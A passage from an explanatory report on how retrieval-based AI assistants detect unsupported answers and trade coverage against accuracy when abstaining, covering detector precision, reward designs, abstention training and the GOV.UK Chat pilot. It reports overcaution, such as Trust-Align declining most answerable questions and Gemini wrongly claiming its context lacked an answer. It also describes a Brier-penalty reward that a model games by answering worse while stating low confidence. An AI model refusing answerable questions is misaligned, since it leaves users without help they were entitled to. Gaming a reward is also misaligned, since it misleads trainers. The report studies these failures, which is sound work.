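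Instructions can't explain Gemini's high rate. Gemini and the OpenAI product were both instructed to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but CustomGPT.ai's product was not, because of a technical limitation. The products seem to follow different policies when a search finds little. Apart from the 18 gap questions, CustomGPT.ai's product cited no documents in 89% of its refusals. Gemini's search attached some text to practically every request, and Gemini almost always answered.

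An empty retrieval result is a simple and useful warning, but it would miss most errors. When the documents did cover a question, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers and 100% of Gemini's came with retrieved text.

Planted questions measure how a system tends to answer, but they don't show whether a particular answer is unsupported. They are also harder to use on the open web, because nobody can verify that a fact is missing from every page. A tester could instead choose speeches whose text they already have, confirm that the assistant's search doesn't return them, and ask the assistant what the speakers said.

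### How many warnings are right

A detector's usefulness also depends on how often sources are missing. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions, 100 of them without a source, and a detector catches 80% of those 100 but wrongly flags 10% of the other 900. It raises 80 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so fewer than half of its warnings are correct. It also misses 20 answers that have no source.

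If b is the share of questions without a source, then

share of warnings that are right = 0.8 × b ÷ (0.8 × b + 0.1 × (1 − b)).

The same detector looks excellent or nearly useless depending on b.

| Questions without a source, per 1,000 | Warnings | Right | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 8 (7%) | 2 |
| 100 | 170 | 80 (47%) | 20 |
| 500 | 450 | 400 (89%) | 100 |

Many experiments, including the one by Lavi and colleagues, use test sets in which about half the questions are unanswerable, which makes warnings look more reliable than they will be in ordinary use. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* makes a related point about its own test of 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, and advises operators to reset their cutoffs for each field. Questions about speeches and FAQ pages probably lack a source more often than questions about main rules, so warnings on them should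 be more trustworthy.

A correct warning in this example means that the source is missing, but the answer may still be true. If 61% of the unsupported answers were true, as in the test by Do Rosario and colleagues, about 49 of the 80 correct warnings would be on true answers. Only about 31 of the 170 warnings would mark answers that are both unsupported and false. The share of false answers would probably be higher for details of obscure speeches, which models are less likely to remember.

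Of the 830 answers without a warning, 20 (2.4%) lack a source, compared with 10% at the start. Those 20 are unlikely to be a random selection, because a detector will tend to miss the cases in which the retrieved pages look most like an answer, which are also the ones that produce composites. Users who take the absence of a warning as confirmation will be most at risk from the missed cases.

### Which methods an outside user can apply

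| Method | What it needs | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency classifier, RINSE | The question and the retrieved passages | The assistant's operator, or a developer whose search tool returns the passages |
| SuffiCE | Graded answers and a model that the developer can train | A developer |
| Probes | The answering model's internal states | Whoever runs the model, including anyone with an open-weight one |
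| Semantic entropy | Several answers to the same question | Any user, though grouping the answers by hand is slow |
| Word-level uncertainty | The probabilities of the words in the answer | A developer whose provider supplies them |
| Claim checking | The answer and its sources | Any user |
| Planted questions | Facts known to be missing from the documents | Anyone who can check the documents |

RINSE reads the internal state of its own small model, so it also works with a commercial model available only through an interface. SuffiCE doesn't have to train the answering model either. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Kimi K2.6's graded answers predicted Kimi's success at least as accurately, by Brier score, as Kimi's own trained estimate. Smaller Qwen models did worse.

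Someone using an ordinary chat assistant can ask the question again in a new conversation or check the claims against the linked pages. Checking the pages is much better for a suspected composite, because the assistant may find the same rule in every new conversation. This check is imperfect, since the user sees the whole current page while the model may have had only a snippet or an old copy. The user can still find out that the page doesn't report what the chair said.

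## Making systems abstain, and what it costs

A detector can estimate how likely an answer is to lack support, but the operator still has to decide what the assistant does with that estimate. Withholding doubtful answers prevents some errors but also loses some correct answers. Developers can restrict a model to its sources, filter its answers or train it to decline, and the losses differ by method.

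### Coverage and accuracy

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, describe any abstaining system with two numbers:

coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions,

risk = wrong answers ÷ questions answered.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gives each answer a confidence score. Of the 40 answers with the highest scores, 38 are right. Of the next 30, 24 are right, and of the last 30, 9 are.

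| The assistant answers | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 100% | 71 | 29 | 71% |
| The 70 it is most confident about | 70% | 62 | 8 | 89% |
| The 40 it is most confident about | 40% | 38 | 2 | 95% |

Withholding the last 30 answers removes 21 wrong ones and loses 9 right ones. Withholding the middle 30 as well removes only 6 more wrong answers and loses 24 more right ones, or four right answers for each wrong one. Withholding the middle 30 makes sense only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good, which may be true of a filing deadline but not of a film's release date. The improvement depends on how good the confidence scores are. If the assistant withheld 30 answers at random, about 71% of the rest would still be right.

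Comparing systems that answer different shares of questions can mislead. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Of all questions, the first answers under 5% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

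### Restricting the model to its sources

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to answer only from the retrieved text. In the *Minecraft* experiment, a strict version of this instruction made models abstain on nearly all unanswerable questions, but they also declined many answerable ones.

The loss grows with the number of failed searches. Suppose a search fails to find the answer to 200 of 1,000 questions. Without the instruction, the model would answer 90 of the 200 correctly, get 70 wrong and abstain on 40. A model that follows the instruction avoids the 70 errors but loses the 90 correct answers. The share of correct answers in this example, 45%, is within the range that Joren and colleagues measured for larger models with insufficient text.

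Models don't always obey an instruction to answer only from the search results. Joren and colleagues had given those models this instruction, and the models still gave many answers that the results did not support, some right and some wrong. An instruction may not have much effect unless it specifies, as Deng's did, what to do when the text lacks the answer.

### Filtering answers by confidence and sufficiency

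Joren and colleagues propose selective generation, which withholds an answer only when two signals together suggest that it is wrong. The first signal is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. For open-weight models, the team sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. That would have cost too much with commercial models, so the team asked those for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. The second signal is a smaller model's yes-or-no judgment of whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question.

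A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to graded answers, combines the two signals. It can take the form

chance of being right = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency)),

where sufficiency is 1 or 0 and the fitting sets a, b and c. The operator then chooses a cutoff. The table uses invented values (a = −2, b = 3, c = 1.5) and a cutoff of 0.7.

| Case | Confidence | Sufficient text | Chance of being right | Result |
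|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact stated in the retrieved text | 0.6 | Yes | 0.79 | Answer |
| "The chair announced six months" | 0.9 | No | 0.67 | Withhold |
| A famous fact recalled from memory | 1.0 | No | 0.73 | Answer |

Unlike a strict instruction, this filter still lets the assistant give a well-remembered fact after a failed search.

Adding the sufficiency label to a filter that uses confidence alone reportedly raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10%. The confidence-only filter already abstains on some questions, so the full benefit of abstaining may be larger. The gain on HotpotQA exceeded 10% for Gemma 27B when the filter was at its strictest, and exceeded 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions. On MuSiQue, where Gemma answered only 18.4% of questions correctly, the fitted filter gave the label no weight, so there was no gain.

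The filter would not help when the search finds a rule but misses the FAQ page that changed it, because the text of the rule still counts as sufficient. In the invented example, a "yes" label raises the score of the outdated answer from 0.67 to 0.90.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A filter works better when the model's confidence is accurate, but models that search tend to be overconfident. Xuan and colleagues tried to correct this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded kinds more likely. They had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and compared several ways of rewarding it.

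One reward, from earlier work, subtracts a Brier penalty from the score for correctness:

reward = correct − λ × (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets the size of the penalty. When λ is 1, a right answer with zero confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence. A model can therefore avoid any penalty by answering badly and admitting it. On Natural Questions, this reward cut the calibration error of a 3-billion-parameter model from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. The model had become honest about answers that were much worse.

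Xuan and colleagues designed the margin-separated reward to prevent this:

if the answer is right, reward = 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²),

if the answer is wrong, reward = −β₂ × q².

A right answer earns 1 point at any confidence, plus a bonus that rises from 0 at zero confidence to β₁ at full confidence. A wrong answer loses nothing at zero confidence and β₂ at full confidence. Any right answer therefore earns at least one point more than any wrong answer, and this minimum gap is the margin. If both weights are 1, an answer with 90% confidence earns 1.99 if right and −0.81 if wrong.

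The weights also determine whether honesty pays. For a model whose chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when

q = β₁ × p ÷ (β₁ × p + β₂ × (1 − p)).

With equal weights, this gives q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If β₂ is twice β₁, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating 43%, so training will teach it to understate its confidence.

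Across three models and three datasets, the margin-separated reward cut calibration error by between 23% and 68%. Accuracy rose in six of the nine cases and never fell by more than 0.7 percentage points. The largest cut was on SimpleQA-verified, where the 3-billion-parameter model's error fell from 0.610 to 0.192. The smallest cut, for a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, left an error of 0.326, so the model's stated confidence still differed widely from its accuracy. Xuan and colleagues tested only small models and short answers. The training also doesn't make a model abstain, so the assistant still needs a confidence cutoff or has to show the confidence to the user.

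### Training a model to decline

Developers can also reward abstention directly. A common scheme gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, as in Kalai and colleagues' proposal with a threshold of 50%, so abstaining scores better on average when the model is more likely to be wrong than right. *KARL* (2026) describes how abstention can rise quickly early in training while accuracy falls. The training compares several replies to the same question, and once all of them are abstentions, they earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from the comparison.

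*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search and sets a separate reward for abstaining on each question. The reward is based on 1 minus the model's estimated chance of answering correctly, so abstaining earns about 0.9 on a question the model gets right 10% of the time and about 0.1 on one it gets right 90% of the time. A further adjustment during training counters refusing too often or too rarely.

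Researchers disagree about how well developers can control the trade-off by changing the reward for abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this gives direct control. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained models with different rewards using TruthRL, which follows the +1, 0, −1 scheme by default, coverage barely changed. The results may differ partly because the first paper included maths problems, while Zhang and colleagues used only factual questions.

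Zhang and colleagues also asked what abstention training improves. If a system answers a fixed share of questions, it can reduce its errors only by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. They compared TruthRL with the model it was trained from, using a filter based on semantic entropy to decide when the original model should abstain. On average, the original model had got wrong 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained and 84.6% of those on which the filter abstained, so TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

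They therefore trained models for accuracy alone and filtered the answers afterwards with a probe of the models' internal states. At matched coverage, the average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other abstention methods. The advantage over TruthRL is small, and the filter did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. However, an operator can change the filter's cutoff at any time, while a model trained to abstain may need retraining to change how often it does so.

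Fine-tuning a model on examples answered "I don't know" can make it give more wrong answers when it works from retrieved text. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned two small models after replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 20% of the training examples, all with text insufficient to answer the question. On MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B's abstentions fell from 53.6% to 38.8% of questions after fine-tuning, and its wrong answers rose from 26.8% to 36.2%. Mistral 7B's wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Over half of the MuSiQue questions they examined had insufficient text. If the training examples were similar, many of the unchanged ones trained the models to give answers that the text did not support.

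Stronger abstention training has the opposite problem. Thakur and colleagues tested three models with this training on their *Minecraft* questions, using one retrieval. Trust-Align 3B and 7B were trained to answer only from documents, and Abstain-R1 was trained to say "I don't know" and name the missing information. All three started from Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | Correct abstention rate | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions |
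|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | – |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |

Trust-Align 3B declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions. The search had missed the needed passage for only about 63 of the 700, so the model had the passage in most of the cases it declined. The declined questions were also only slightly harder than average for the original Qwen model, which scored 43.2% on them and 49.1% overall.

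Most of Abstain-R1's improvement came from its prompt, which by itself raised the original model's correct abstention rate from 35.7% to 75.7%. Training added another 12 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no special abstention training, yet it matched Abstain-R1's abstention rate and attempted more of the answerable questions.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the three models move along the existing trade-off without improving it. The test is somewhat unfair because the benchmark allows answers from memory, whereas Trust-Align's training discouraged such answers and Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieved text. Still, a developer who used one of these models in a general assistant would face the same mismatch.

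Gemini's caution also led it to miss an answer that was in its context. Asked which mob (a creature in the game) would scare off a cave spider, it replied that the context did not contain the answer, although the top passage said that cave spiders are afraid of armadillos.

### GOV.UK Chat

Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) runs a public assistant that answers only from official guidance. According to GDS's October 2025 transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, the software instructs the language model, which was Claude Sonnet 4 at the time, to ignore its training data. The assistant could search about 100,000 of GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages. GDS left out document types likely to contain personal data, along with other material it considered unsuitable for a chatbot. A language model checks each answer before the user sees it, and the answer comes with links to the pages used and a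 reminder to check them.

GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. By March 2026, accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, and the assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to the answers given, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions got an accurate answer, 9 got an inaccurate one and 12 got no answer. Many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question.

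In the first pilot, some users got no answer because of how they had phrased their question. GDS then let the assistant ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous. This can help the assistant answer more questions without guessing, but it would not help when the question is clear and the search can't find the right page.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) ran a smaller test in May 2026, described in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Some answers were good. For example, the assistant correctly said that £5,000 of bank interest was below the £10,000 of savings income above which people must register for self-assessment. But it said that giving a house to a sister would not incur capital gains tax. Such a gift generally counts as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due.

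LITRG also asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to give back a heating payment. The answer began with an unqualified "No", which is right only if the person's taxable income from all sources is within the £35,000 limit. The reply later advised checking this, but someone who read only the first line would have missed that advice.

LITRG found accuracy below 90%, but it published no figure and asked only a few questions, all about tax, so its result doesn't contradict GDS's average across all topics. The test still shows that an assistant restricted to official guidance can give confident wrong answers. It's unclear from the published replies whether the assistant missed a page, misread one or used its memory despite the instruction. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the assistant experimental in August 2026.

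GOV.UK Chat should not answer a question about a minister's speech, because it is meant to stay within guidance. But if the guidance had not yet been updated to reflect the speech, a user who asked "How long is the grace period?" would still get the old figure.

### Sources only, or memory as a supplement

A government has good reasons to restrict its assistant. People will treat the reply as an official statement, and a linked page lets them check it and see what to dispute. Officials can also correct a page the same day, which they can't do with what a model learned in training. Leaving 12 questions in 100 unanswered may be acceptable for such a service, particularly if users can turn to a helpline.

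Cyrus Rashtchian, who worked with Joren on sufficient context, defends the use of memory. Rashtchian told the technology news site VentureBeat that retrieval should serve a model as "augmentation of its knowledge", and that the model should still fill gaps and recognise ambiguous questions. Joren and colleagues give an example of such a gap. The question was who originally voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the retrieved text, *Mickey's Safari* was a video game and Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but nothing in the text placed the game in the Mickey Mouse series. A system that required every step to be in the text would not answer.

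But Rashtchian doesn't want models to fill every gap. If a customer asks for a discount and the retrieved text describes a current promotion, the model can answer. If the text is months old or has special conditions, Rashtchian wants the model to express uncertainty or refer the customer to a person.

The better policy depends on the kind of claim. It is common knowledge that a game called *Mickey's Safari* features Mickey Mouse, and an error would be easy to notice. Models are bad at remembering details such as what a regulator's chair said on one occasion, and an error attributes a false statement to a real person. An assistant should therefore have a source for a speech before it reports the content as fact. It can still use memory to understand the question and work out where to look.

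### Answering from memory with a label

An assistant can also give the remembered answer and say that it came from memory. After the failed search for the chair's speech, it might write: "I found the rule and some commentary, but no text of the speech. I recall the chair announcing six months, but I could not confirm that." The user then has a lead and knows what to check.

Software can reliably produce part of this label from its record of searches and opened pages. Identifying what came from memory is harder. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested ways to do so without access to the model's internal states. One method tried to reveal whether the model depended on the retrieved text by changing that text to favour a different answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.656, slightly below two control methods at 0.663 and 0.672. The paper concludes that a reliable measurement has to be counterfactual, meaning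 it must establish what the model would have answered if the retrieved text had been different. This requires at least one extra run per answer.

A label saying whether the sources support a claim is easier to justify than one saying where the model got the claim. A claim checker can test the statement "None of the pages I found reports this", which is also the one the user most needs. That statement remains true whether the six-month figure came from the rule, from memory or from both.

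For a label to help, it must also lead people to check the answer. In the first example of this section, the assistant could show the middle 30 answers with a label, 24 of them right and 6 wrong, instead of withholding them. Users who ignored the label would accept all 30, and users who rejected every labeled answer would be no better off than if the assistant had abstained.

The closest user study is *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026). Crowd workers saw two answers to the same question, one better than the other, and chose which they trusted more. They then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again. In two of the three versions, the weaker answer came from the model's memory, and workers read in its explanation that it had no traceable origin or no verifiable references. The third version dealt with incomplete answers.

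In 300 comparisons across all three versions, workers chose the better answer 84 times without explanations and 165 times with them. They switched from the weaker answer to the better one in 23 of 100 comparisons when a label covered the whole answer, and in 27 of 100 when the explanations covered individual claims. Some workers ignored sources on opinion questions, and others preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or more practical.

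These labels clearly influenced people, but the evidence is limited. Only 21 workers took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. They also had a sourced answer beside the one from memory, but a user whose search has failed has no sourced answer to compare. The study treated the answer from memory as the worse one by design, so it doesn't show whether people would keep trusting a labelled answer that happened to be right.

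In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), a plain label stating that AI had been involved in producing content worked as a general warning. One participant described the banner as "a warning vs being informative". A graded indicator of how well sources supported the content did more to help people distinguish true from false. The experiment was not about memory, but a bare "from memory" tag could likewise make users distrust right and wrong answers alike.

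Having the model explain why its memory is reliable would probably do harm. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking facts that an AI system had extracted from documents: the full source text, retrieved passages and explanations written by a language model. The explanations made checking quick, but people who used them were less likely to notice errors. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an earlier study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could verify made them rely less on wrong ones.

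*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the claim. A labelled answer should therefore have no link beside the remembered figure.

None of these studies tested a label that reports a failed search. A direct test would show people single answers that an assistant gave from memory, some right and some wrong. Only some of the answers would include a statement of what the assistant had looked for. The test would measure how often people checked the answers and what they finally believed.
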